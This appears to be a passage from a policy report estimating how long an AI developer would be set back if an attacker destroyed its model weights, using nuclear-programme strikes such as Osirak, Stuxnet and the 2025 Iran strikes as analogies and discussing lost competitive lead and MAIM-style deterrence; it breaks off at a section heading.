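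## What attacks on nuclear programmes did to knowledge and to time

No one is known to have destroyed a leading AI developer's weights, so the closest precedents are attacks on nuclear programmes. Countries have attacked nuclear facilities more than a dozen times since 1941, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. Many officials and scholars conclude from these attacks that a state can rebuild its facilities because bombs don't erase what its scientists have learned.

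Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has often made this argument about Iran. "You can't unlearn what you've learned," he said in March 2026, according to IANS's *War can't erase Iran nuclear know-how* (2026). The Jerusalem Post reports that Grossi thought rebuilding was "very possible" because it would require no new research.

But this lesson is about whether a state can recover, and says little about how long recovery takes. The delay from an attack is

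delay = date the state reaches its goal after the attack − date it would have reached it without the attack

None of the states in the cases below has built a nuclear weapon, so both dates are guesses. Estimates for the same attack can differ by many years.

### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s took less than two minutes to destroy Osirak, a French-supplied reactor in Iraq that had not yet started operating. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated in 2002 that the attack had delayed Iraq's programme by as much as 15 years. Reiter argues in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* that the attack caused no substantial delay.

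Much of the disagreement is about what Iraq could have done with the reactor. The CIA estimated that it could make 1 kilogram of plutonium a year, Iraq's own scientists 2, the French 4 and the Israelis 8. Even the most sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms, so making enough for a first bomb would have taken eight months to five years. The US Congressional Research Service thought 10 to 30 years more likely.

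All these estimates assume that Iraq could have evaded inspection, which Reiter doubts. Diverting enough plutonium for one weapon would have meant moving highly radioactive rods about 1,200 times, in front of French technicians who were there every day. It would also have used extra fuel, and France, the supplier, could have stopped deliveries.

Iraq responded to the raid by expanding the programme and hiding it. By Reiter's account, it grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Saddam Hussein brought back the country's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, who had been in prison since 1979. France declined to rebuild the reactor, and Iraq turned to enriching uranium, mainly with centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed. By August 1990, Iraq had one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000 more, which Jafar expected to have ready by 1993 or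 1994.

Reiter considers Jeremy Tamsett's defence of the raid the best argued. Tamsett points out that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991, and credits the raid with forcing it to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which proved too difficult. Reiter replies that Iraqi scientists also hadn't finished designing a weapon by 1991. They would have needed a design whichever material they used, so Iraq would probably have had no bomb by then even if the reactor had survived.

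Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which uses newer Iraqi sources, finds that Israel's raid triggered a secret weapons programme that hadn't existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. A decade later, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a weapon. Reiter dates Saddam's order to build one to December 1979, before the raid, but relies on the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist whose reliability several others have disputed.

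The 1991 Gulf War, followed by sanctions and inspections, then stopped Iraq from going further. Kenneth Pollack, a former member of the US National Security Council, argues that Israel's 1981 raid delayed Iraq just long enough for this to happen. By that reasoning, even a short delay can become permanent if something else stops the project before it recovers. But Israel couldn't have known at the time that Iraq would invade Kuwait nine years later.

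### Syria, 2007

In September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar, in eastern Syria. American officials later said it was a nearly finished reactor that North Korea had helped build. Syria denied this, cleared the site and put up another building there. There is no public evidence that it tried to replace the reactor, and within four years the country was in a civil war.

The best case that an attack can end a nuclear programme rests on Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria. *The Begin Doctrine*, published by the Israeli research institute INSS, argues that both raids postponed the programmes for much longer than the technical delay alone. Amos Yadlin, who flew in the Osirak raid in Iraq and later headed Israeli military intelligence, wrote that neither programme was ever "fully resumed". The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*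 calls this misleading at best, given how much nuclear work Iraq did after 1981. The objection is strong for Iraq but doesn't apply to Syria.

Syria may have found it harder to recover because much of the necessary knowledge was in North Korea. The argument that bombs can't destroy knowledge applies only if the target has that knowledge. Similarly, an AI developer that trained its own model would know how to do it again, but a state that had only stolen a copy of someone else's weights might not.

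### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, malware widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) estimated the damage from IAEA inspection reports. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of the highest number it had installed. In the worst-affected of the plant's three units, inspectors found 11 of the 18 groups of centrifuges disconnected. Part of that unit was still out of action in August 2010.

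Despite this damage, the plant produced enriched uranium significantly faster between November 2009 and February 2010 than before, and kept up the higher rate for months. Up to a tenth of the centrifuges broke each year anyway, so the technicians were used to replacing them. Israel National News, summarising a Washington Post report, says the IAEA's records show a "feverish" and apparently successful repair effort.

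Estimates of how long sabotage delayed Iran's nuclear programme range from nothing to five years or more. The security company Kaspersky suggested that Stuxnet might have set Iran back five years or more. American officials put the delay from the wider sabotage campaign at a year and a half to two years. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, argues that the evidence for any effect is circumstantial and that Iran may even have benefited. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*, Barzashka's reasons include that the attack made Iran guard its facilities better, and that Iran could make progress quietly because the world thought the programme had suffered a major setback.

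Barzashka and Albright's team agree that output rose but differ over what it would have been without the attack. In a later analysis, which Dawn quotes, Albright and his co-authors concluded that Stuxnet delayed the plant's expansion and used up scarce replacement centrifuges, but didn't delay the build-up of low-enriched uranium. Barzashka accepts that growth might have been faster without the attack. In any case, the effect didn't last. Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to the Cato Institute.

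Like an attack on weights, Stuxnet left the staff, the buildings and most of the machines intact. Iran also had spare machines. An AI developer's equivalent would be a spare copy of the weights, but in the scenario considered here every copy is lost.

### Iran since June 2025

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear and military sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States later struck the nuclear facilities at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Officials gave very different estimates of the delay. Africanews' *IAEA chief suggests Iran could rebuild nuclear infrastructure* (2025) mentions a US intelligence report that put the delay at only a few months. In July the Pentagon estimated one to two years. Israel's Atomic Energy Commission said the strikes had set back Iran's ability to make nuclear weapons by many years, and President Trump said they had "obliterated" the sites.

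The estimates conflict partly because they refer to different kinds of recovery. Grossi thought Iran could have "a few cascades of centrifuges" (groups of linked centrifuges) enriching uranium within months, according to Michigan Public (2025). But restarting a few cascades is much easier than replacing three large facilities. In November 2025, Grossi said that Iran would need time to rebuild its industrial base, though it still had the knowledge and material for a few weapons (Iran International, *IAEA chief says Iran still capable of building nuclear weapons*, 2025).

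In March 2026, Tulsi Gabbard, then US director of national intelligence, told the Senate that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability since the strikes. CBS News' *U.N. nuclear watchdog chief says "a lot has survived"* reports this alongside Grossi's view that much of Iran's nuclear capability remained. Both could be right, because Iran may have kept usable equipment without trying to rebuild. The actual delay can therefore be longer than the time a state needs to rebuild.

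Iran also had little time to rebuild undisturbed. A second war began on 28 February 2026, and Iran's nuclear facilities came under attack again, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. In March, Grossi told an interviewer that only nuclear war could end Iran's nuclear ambitions, according to Washington Examiner's *Only nuclear war can destroy Iran's nuclear ambitions, IAEA chief says*.

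By November 2026 the extent of the recovery was still unknown. Iran hadn't let inspectors return to any of the nuclear facilities bombed in June 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The strikes had destroyed or badly damaged all its known enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, which Iran had declared in 2025 but never allowed the IAEA to inspect. The agency didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026). Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" on 19 November.

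Much of the uncertainty is about uranium that Iran had already enriched. Before the first strikes it had over 400 kilograms at 60 percent purity, and reaching that level takes most of the work needed to get to weapons grade. Grossi said in March 2026 that he expected this material to survive the war, though some of it was under rubble. If Iran can recover the uranium, it can skip nearly all the enrichment, much as an AI developer with a late checkpoint could skip most of its training.

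### Killing the scientists

An attacker can also try to destroy knowledge by killing the people who have it. Gunmen and bombers killed several Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2012, while Iran's stock of enriched uranium kept growing. In November 2020, assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western intelligence agencies regarded as the head of Iran's past weapons work. Five months later, Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent for the first time.

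In June 2025 Israel killed many more scientists at once. Its ambassador to France, Joshua Zarka, told the Associated Press that at least 14 had died and that losing the whole group would set Iran's programme back by years. Daily Sabah's *Iran can't 'disinvent' nuclear tech, may soon resume enrichment* reported that Western governments were more cautious, saying that losing experts might slow Iran but that its gains in knowledge were permanent.

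The earlier killings are good evidence that enrichment doesn't depend on a handful of people. They are much weaker evidence about weapon design, because fewer people know how to do it and there is no public record of Iran's progress. Nobody outside Iran can yet say how much the deaths in 2025 slowed that work.

### What a comparison of all the attacks found

Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann studied 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007 to see whether they delayed the target's ability to build a bomb. They found that peacetime attacks caused modest delays. Wartime attacks delayed programmes less, because the attackers often missed or didn't know where the important facilities were. Attacks worked best when the target was still far from having a weapon, which is also when they are hardest to justify under international law.

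The sample is small, especially for peacetime. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012), a summary of their research, counts only two peacetime strikes since 1941, the Israeli raids on Iraq and Syria. The finding about peacetime attacks therefore depends heavily on the Iraqi case, Osirak, about which historians still disagree. The wartime cases are also hard to interpret, because the fighting disrupted everything else the target was doing.

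Fuhrmann and Kreps predicted that strikes on Iran would be less effective than those on Iraq and Syria, because Iran had spread out its facilities, might have secret ones, and depended less on foreign suppliers. It also had enough skilled people to rebuild "in relatively short order". They were right that secrecy would matter, as the uninspected plant at Isfahan shows. But the known plants do not appear to have recovered quickly, perhaps because Iran expected further attacks. A Belfer Center policy brief similarly distinguishes a state with one suspicious research reactor from one that is mastering every stage of making nuclear fuel. A leading AI developer is more like the second state, because it has already carried out every stage of training itself.

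### How knowledge can disappear

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) makes the strongest case that knowledge can be lost. It argues that designing a nuclear weapon depends on tacit knowledge as well as on equations and diagrams. If designers stopped work and no new generation learned from them, nuclear weapons would have been uninvented in the limited but important sense that a later project would have to reinvent part of the work, even with the old documents.

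The Manhattan Project, the wartime American effort to build the atomic bomb, gives an idea of how much such know-how there is. Its physicists first thought producing the plutonium or uranium would be the hard part. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi's popular summary in The Independent, Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many for engineering work the physicists had underestimated.

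After the United States stopped sharing nuclear information in 1946, Britain had to build a bomb without the American factories, though several of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. It decided to make one in January 1947 and tested it in October 1952. Much of that time went into building reactors and producing plutonium, which Britain had to do despite its scientists' experience. An AI developer that lost its weights but still had its computers would not face an equivalent task.

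The uninvention argument is about forgetting over decades. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) applies a similar idea to disarmament, in which a country would dismantle its materials, institutions and expertise together and let the know-how fade. If a developer starts retraining within weeks of losing its weights in an attack, its engineers will not have had time to forget, because most of them will have done the same work in the past year.

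Fogbank, a classified material in the American W76 warhead, is the best-documented case of a country struggling to remake something it had once made. The United States manufactured it in the 1980s and needed more in the 2000s to extend the warheads' lives. By then, few records of the process survived and almost everyone who knew it had retired or left, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit for Congress. The only part of the original facilities that remained was a small pilot plant.

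The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the warheads, thought two years of practice would be enough to relearn the process. It planned to open a new plant in March 2005 but opened it about a year late. In March 2007 the agency discovered problems with the final batches of Fogbank, and an emergency effort failed to fix them in time. The agency finished the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year behind schedule. Dealing with the problem cost $69 million, including $23 million to develop a substitute material.

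NNSA began successfully producing Fogbank in spring 2008, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. That was about two years after the new plant opened, roughly the time the agency had originally allowed for practice. So the agency needed those two years because it had lost knowledge, but it missed its deadline mostly because the plant was built late. GAO also notes that the agency stopped using the pilot plant in 2003 for lack of money and didn't resume until 2004, which gave it fewer chances to practise.

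The original workers had never had some of the missing knowledge. The Los Alamos laboratory found that the raw material used in the 1980s had contained an essential impurity, which a modern cleaning process was removing. The original workers hadn't known that the impurity mattered. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* gives the same explanation.

An AI training recipe could depend on similar accidents. A bug in a filter might keep useful web pages, and an engineer rewriting the filter from memory would probably leave the bug out. The model might then turn out worse for no obvious reason. A developer that still had its code would reproduce the accident without understanding it, which is a good reason to run the old recipe unchanged on a small model before trying to improve it. If the developer had lost its code and many of its staff as well, Fogbank would be a much closer comparison.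 But a test run on a small model takes hours or days, so AI engineers could find such mistakes faster than NNSA did.

### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Like enriched uranium, trained weights are the product of a long and expensive process, and an attacker can destroy them without destroying the knowledge of how to make more. Most of the differences between the two make recovery easier for an AI developer than for a nuclear programme, though a few make it harder.

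| Feature | Nuclear programme | AI developer that loses only its weights | Which side it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the product | Impossible | Costs almost nothing | Defender |
| Materials | Uranium and specialised parts, often from abroad | Data and electricity | Defender |
| Machines | Usually the attacker's main target | Still working | Defender |
| Stage of the project | Usually unfinished | Has already made the product once | Defender |
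| Use of the product in rebuilding | None | Lost models wrote code, made data and graded answers | Attacker |
| Hiding the rebuilding | Possible in small or underground plants | Difficult on the largest clusters | Attacker |

Copying the weights helps a developer most if it is done before an attack. A developer that loses nine of ten copies still has the complete weights, whereas if Iran loses half of its enriched uranium, it loses half of the work that went into it. The attacker also can't easily check whether it missed a copy. The IAEA can't yet account for hundreds of kilograms of uranium in Iran, and a copy of the weights would be much easier to hide.

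If an attacker did find every copy, the surviving machines would matter more. The bombing raids on Iraq, Syria and Iran all destroyed facilities, so the estimated delays are mostly construction time. For a closer comparison, suppose someone had destroyed all 8,271 kilograms of Iran's low-enriched uranium in 2013 but left the centrifuges running. Iran had added an average of about 1,500 kilograms a year since 2008, so replacing the stock at that rate would have taken five and a half years. An AI developer with the 200,000-chip cluster would need only about six days to repeat a pre-training run of 10^26 FLOP, and 88 days for the whole rebuild, because its machines are so fast relative to the amount of computation the model requires.

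This advantage disappears if the attacker destroys the chips too. Leading AI chips, like Iraq's reactor, come from a few suppliers, and governments already restrict their export. A developer whose government was on good terms with those suppliers could order replacements. One that relied on smuggled chips might wait far longer, as Iraq did after France declined to rebuild Osirak.

Estimating the delay from lost weights also avoids the main problem in estimating the delay at Osirak, which is that nobody knows whether Iraq would have built a bomb without the raid. The AI developer already had a working model before the attack, so the estimate depends on how long rebuilding it would take, not on whether the project would have succeeded.

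Attacking weights has an advantage over attacking uranium stocks when the lost models were helping to do the work. Losing uranium doesn't make physicists less productive, but losing weights can slow down the engineers who have to replace them, as the earlier estimates of AI's share of research labour suggest. In that respect, destroying weights is partly like killing scientists, except that retraining brings the lost help back.

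Iraq multiplied its scientific staff more than seventeenfold after the attack on its Osirak reactor. A leading AI developer is already spending heavily and probably couldn't expand nearly as much, but its government might provide money, computers and protection. The work could also move out of sight, as Iraq's did, although a cluster of 200,000 chips uses hundreds of megawatts of electricity and is hard to conceal.

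An attacker could also strike again during the rebuild, as Israel and the United States did in Iran. Each new attack on a nuclear plant can destroy months of construction, but the AI developer would have a new checkpoint every few hours and could send copies to places the attacker had not reached. After the first loss it would have strong reason to do so, even if its old security rules had kept all the weights in one place.

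## Turning a delay into a lost lead over followers

A developer that has rebuilt its best model is back where it was on the day of the loss, but its competitors have had months to catch up. Whether it is still ahead depends mostly on how big its lead was and how much new research it did during the rebuild.

### Measuring how far behind the followers are

Researchers usually measure a gap by looking back to when the leader reached the follower's current level. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) matches each major open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on an index combining many tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier, so open models were about three months behind. Amazon's Ergo,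 the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

A gap measured this way grows by a day every day until a follower releases a better model. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. A developer's measured lead can therefore vary by a month or more depending on how recently its followers released a model.

Epoch AI used its own index to compare Chinese and American models. For each day since 2023, it counted how long it had been since the leading American model last scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap averaged seven months up to December 2025. The longest gap was 14 months, the time it took for a Chinese model to surpass GPT-4.

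*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), combines results from many tests by estimating how capable a model must be to solve each task. It found GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. CAISI had previously put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

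Gaps in hacking ability get particular attention because of the security risks. In October 2026, Barry compared GLM-5.3 with older closed models for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK's AI Security Institute made a similar comparison in July and found that GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old closed model on short tasks and a seven-month-old one on long attacks against simulated networks.

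| Source | Comparison | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Open-weight and closed models, December 2026 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, average for January to May 2026 | 4 |
| Barry | The same in cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
| AISI | The same in cybersecurity, July 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
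| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models, June 2026 | 6 overall, 4 in cybersecurity |
| Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, April 2026 | 8 |

The choice of tests explains some of the differences. GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview look almost equal on competition mathematics problems, where they scored 98.6 and 99.5 percent. But on a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent and Mythos Preview 57 percent. Z.ai described its model's coding ability as roughly between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. But CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test, whose questions Z.ai couldn't have trained on.

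A developer can have almost no lead in one kind of work and a large one in another. Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, beat Claude Fable 5 in one evaluator's tests of website coding when it was released in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted this result with earlier estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. A week later, the British and American government testers UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On average, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company's network, while the best American models completed 28.5.

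### Looking back and looking forward

After a developer loses its weights, the useful measure of its lead is how long a follower will take to reach the lost model's level. The published gaps measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. The two are equal only if the follower now progresses as fast as the leader did then.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) illustrates the difference between how far behind followers are and how long they need to catch up. It uses METR's data on the longest tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a person would need. Closed models could do tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could, and the closed models' task length was doubling every 5.5 months. At that rate, they had been at the open models' level 4.4 months earlier. But the open models' task length was doubling every 3.9 months,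 so they would need only about 3.1 months to reach the closed models' current level.

By contrast, Epoch AI's figures suggest that followers would need longer to catch up than the usual measure of their lag implies. In its data for early 2026, open models were on average four months, or eight index points, behind. Epoch AI also reports that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and a follower improving at that rate would need nearly seven months to gain eight points. The frontier probably rose faster than its long-run average in early 2026, which would make the lag look short when measured by how long ago the best models had the followers' current score. So if a lead is about four months by that measure, followers could need anywhere from three to seven months to catch up.

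### Why public gaps misstate the real lead

All these comparisons use models that someone outside the company can test. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A rough correction is

real lead = public gap + months the leader holds its models back − months the follower does

If the leader releases its models three months before the follower but tests them for four months before release, while the follower tests for only one, the leader's real lead is six months. OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after its training ended, and Anthropic's strongest model in November 2026 was unreleased.

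Followers also have their models before outsiders can download them. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 but didn't publish the weights until November, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Raschka uses the date the weights came out, which overstates Moonshot's own lag by up to five weeks. On AISI's simulated networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which dates from June. AISI says Mythos 5 isn't Anthropic's most capable model.

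The lead and the rebuild delay should be measured to the same milestone. The earlier estimate of 88 days for losing only the weights includes 30 days of testing before release, so a comparison of released models should use all 88 days. A comparison of models available for internal research should use 58 days, when the developer can start using its rebuilt model, and should include the follower's unreleased models.

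The nearest follower may also be another American company. In Epoch AI's data from late May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 158.2, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash 156.3 and Claude Opus 4.7 156.2. A two-point lead is less than two months of progress at the average rate, and the margins of error overlap. A three-month delay could easily push a company out of first place among American developers while leaving it ahead of every Chinese one.

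The United States as a whole would lose much less of its lead than the developer would. Suppose the best American model is seven months ahead of the best Chinese one, and the second-best American developer is two months behind the first. If only the first developer loses its weights, the American lead falls to five months while that developer rebuilds.

### Calculating the lead that remains

Suppose the leader and its follower normally progress at the same speed, so that the lead stays constant. While the leader rebuilds, the follower keeps moving, and the leader makes only part of its usual research progress. Then

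lead on recovery = old lead − delay × (1 − share of normal research progress kept up)

If a developer with a six-month lead is delayed by four months but keeps up half its research, it is still four months ahead when it recovers. If it does no new research, it is two months ahead. With the same delay, a developer that started only three months ahead and does no new research ends up one month behind.

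| Old lead | Delay | Lead if no research continues | Lead if half the research continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 0 | 1.5 months |
| 6 months | 3 months | 3 months | 4.5 months |
| 3 months | 4 months | 1 month behind | 1 month |
| 6 months | 4 months | 2 months | 4 months |
| 3 months | 9 months | 6 months behind | 1.5 months behind |
| 6 months | 9 months | 3 months behind | 1.5 months |

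The three-month delay assumes the project loses only its weights. If it also loses its data and code, a pessimistic estimate is nine months, the time Meta's new lab took.

How much research continues during the rebuild depends on how many people and chips the rebuild uses and how much of the research the lost models were doing. By the earlier estimates, 10 to 60 percent of the labour would remain without those models. If the rebuild also takes half the research chips, research would progress at 21 to 55 percent of its normal speed under the model Tadepalli used. A three-month delay then shortens the lead by 1.3 to 2.4 months.

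The lost lead could be smaller than that if the developer moved the chips that serve its customers to research. The developer could also keep installing new chips during the rebuild, and some of the normal progress at the frontier comes from having more chips.

But not all research done during the rebuild shows up in the rebuilt model. If engineers discover an improvement to pre-training in the second month, it comes too late for a run that finished in the first. When the rebuild ends, the developer has a model about as good as the one it lost, so its lead in finished models has shrunk by the whole delay. It benefits from the later research when it trains its next model. A developer with a three-month lead and a four-month delay would be a month behind at first, even if half its research had continued, and would regain a one-month lead only with its next release.

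### The months without a frontier model

The formula also doesn't cover the time before recovery. A developer whose lead eventually falls from six months to four loses its own models on the first day, rather than losing ground gradually. Unless a rival sells it access, it has to work with open-weight models, which were about three months behind the best public ones in December 2026 and would be further behind any the developer had kept private.

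A company that lost its weights would most obviously lose revenue. At Anthropic's rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026, 88 days of computing and infrastructure would cost more than $9 billion. Much of that spending would continue under long contracts, with few or no sales of the company's own models to cover it. Customers would move to competitors, and some would stay, giving those competitors more money for research. Investors or a government could cover the losses, but a follower with less money might not survive a gap that a leader could.

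A government that relied on the model for defence would care more about what it could use during those months. A rival with a model of similar strength would be well ahead in practice until the rebuild was complete. The government could have a working model again sooner than ordinary customers, because in an emergency it might accept one that had not been fully tested.

### What changes the size of the loss

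Followers that train on the leader's outputs (distillation) may slow down too, because they would lose that source of training data. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was weak at hacking despite doing well elsewhere. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, and lists a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on their developers.

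If the follower progresses at 80 percent of its usual speed while the leader's model is gone, a four-month delay in which half the leader's research continues shortens the leader's lead by 1.2 months instead of two. The follower would slow down less if it could get equally good answers from another American company's model. It may also have stored enough of the lost model's answers to keep using them for months.

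Each month of delay sets a project back further when progress is faster. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. At 14 points a year, a two-month delay amounts to about 2.3 points of lost progress. If the rate doubled again, the same delay would amount to about 4.7 points.

The loss is even greater if the leader's own models make it faster than its followers. Suppose they let it progress at twice the followers' speed. Without an attack, it would extend a six-month lead to ten months over the next four months. If it lost its weights and its research fell to half its previous speed for those four months, it would only keep pace with the followers, and its lead would stay at six months. The attack would therefore reduce its lead by four months, twice as much as in the basic calculation.

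Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, has studied how retraining would affect a software intelligence explosion, the extreme case in which AI systems improve AI methods faster and faster without needing more chips. Each new method may require a new training run, but Davidson argues that this wouldn't prevent the acceleration, because a developer can use part of each gain in efficiency to make the next run shorter.

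For example, suppose each new generation of methods halves the computation needed for a given capability. A developer that uses the whole gain to train a better model will spend the same time on every run. If it instead splits the gain equally between a better model and a shorter run, each run will take about 71 percent as long as the one before. If the first run takes 100 days, the next three will take about 71, 50 and 35, and all the runs, including the first, will never total more than about 341 days. In practice, safety tests and the sequential steps of reinforcement learning would stop the runs from shrinking indefinitely.

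A developer that lost its weights while its models were doing most of its research could retrain relatively quickly, since it would still have the newest methods. But its research would slow sharply until it had retrained them, and even a few weeks of delay could erase a lead that had taken much longer to build. A loss just before AI began to accelerate the developer's research might do less harm, provided that its followers weren't about to begin a similar acceleration.

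Rivals may lose their weights as well, through the same flaw in shared software or through retaliation. If a leader and its follower both lose three months and continue the same share of their research during the delay, the lead doesn't change. Any project that escaped the damage gains on both. The delay also matters less if the follower relied on the leader's country for chips or cloud computing and loses access after an attack.

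### Comparison with losing the computers

A 2026 simulation of military strikes on American and Chinese AI computers estimates how much the strikes would delay each country in reaching a chosen future capability. It uses forecasts of each country's chips and a model of how computing power speeds up software research. In the simulation, China has about 9 percent of the world's AI computing power at the time of the strike.

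In the simulation, destroying 50 to 90 percent of a country's existing AI chips has little effect, because the country adds more computing power each year than the year before. Destroying chip factories causes a peak delay nearly ten times as long, but only if it happens before developers have installed most of the chips they need. Doing both keeps the attack effective for longer, and repeatedly destroying new chips has the largest effect. The delays range from roughly one to five years. For a strike in the last year before superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, the delay is at most three years in every scenario.

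The country under attack can offset much of this by pooling its surviving chips. In the simulation, the leading company gets nine-tenths of them, along with nine-tenths of all new chips. It uses them all for research, whereas before it used 37 percent of its chips to serve customers. Pooling nearly cancels the delay from a combined strike on data centres and chip factories. After the lightest attacks, the leading company could end up with more chips than it would have had in peacetime.

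These results depend on the country still building data centres at the planned rate, though private investors might hesitate to pay for buildings that an enemy had just shown it could destroy. The simulation also assumes that software keeps improving quickly, steadily reducing the number of chips needed to reach the target.

Losing only the weights is much less serious. The earlier calculation gave a loss of 1.3 to 2.4 months of progress for a three-month delay, so even the shortest delay in the simulation's rough range is five times as long. There would still be a difference if both estimates were off by a good deal, but it would be smaller if the project also lost its data, code and key staff.

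Pooling chips would also help less after a loss of weights, because most of the 88 days go to reinforcement learning and testing, which extra chips hardly shorten. Access to another company's model would help far more. If the government persuaded or ordered a company to share weights two months behind the lost ones, the developer could start from those on the first day.

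## Whether months of delay would deter a state

A government deciding whether to race for superintelligence has to weigh what it might win against what rivals might do to stop it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed MAIM because they believed the fear of sabotage could sway that decision. The methods debated since then range from hacking to missile strikes. Destroying weights is one of the milder options because it spares the chips, the staff and the buildings, and by the earlier estimate it would delay a well-equipped developer by about three months.

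### Denial and punishment

David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* (MIRI, 2025) distinguishes two ways to deter an opponent. Deterrence by denial makes the other side expect to fail, as when a country arms an ally so that an invasion would probably be repelled. Deterrence by punishment makes the other side expect to end up worse off even if it succeeds, as when a country threatens an invader with economic sanctions.

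A threat to destroy weights is mainly a threat of denial, because it targets the AI project itself. But the denial is temporary, since the developer will have an equally capable model again once it retrains. The threat is also partly one of punishment, because the bills and lost sales during a rebuild could ruin a company, though they would matter little to a large state that expected to gain lasting dominance.

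A company might therefore be easier to deter than its government. But the company might instead back up its weights, which is much easier than giving up its research.

MAIM's supporters describe an escalation ladder of increasingly severe responses, from covert sabotage to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. The responses at the top of the ladder are punishment. Abecassis notes that strategists usually consider denial more stable and less likely to escalate, so a state that resorts to punishment because denial is too weak accepts a greater risk of war.

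### What a delay could achieve

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that sabotage can be useful even if the rival carries on. It shows how strongly the attacker objects and that the attacker may go further. The rival then has to spend money on protection instead of research. If the rival responds by fortifying its project and refusing to talk, other states learn something about its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja hope to hold off a dangerous race for some years, until states can verify what is happening in one another's data centres. They doubt that states would accept inspections without the pressure of sabotage.

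*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes tying the threat of sabotage to particular activities, above all an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. According to the paper, most projections put the time from the start of a recursion to superintelligence at months to years. A three-month delay would matter much more during a recursion than ten years before one, especially because the lost models would have been doing the research.

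Three months is very little time to negotiate an inspection agreement from scratch, though it might be enough to finish one that diplomats had already drafted. The delay could also let the follower catch up, which would reduce its fear of being dominated.

Sabotage can fail as a signal, however, because an unexplained loss of weights could look like an accident or the work of an angry employee. The developer wouldn't know what it was supposed to stop doing. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the risk of sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody can identify the saboteur. That is true of the general risk, but an attacker with a specific demand has to reveal itself, at least privately, and may then face retaliation.

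### Why a delay may be too little

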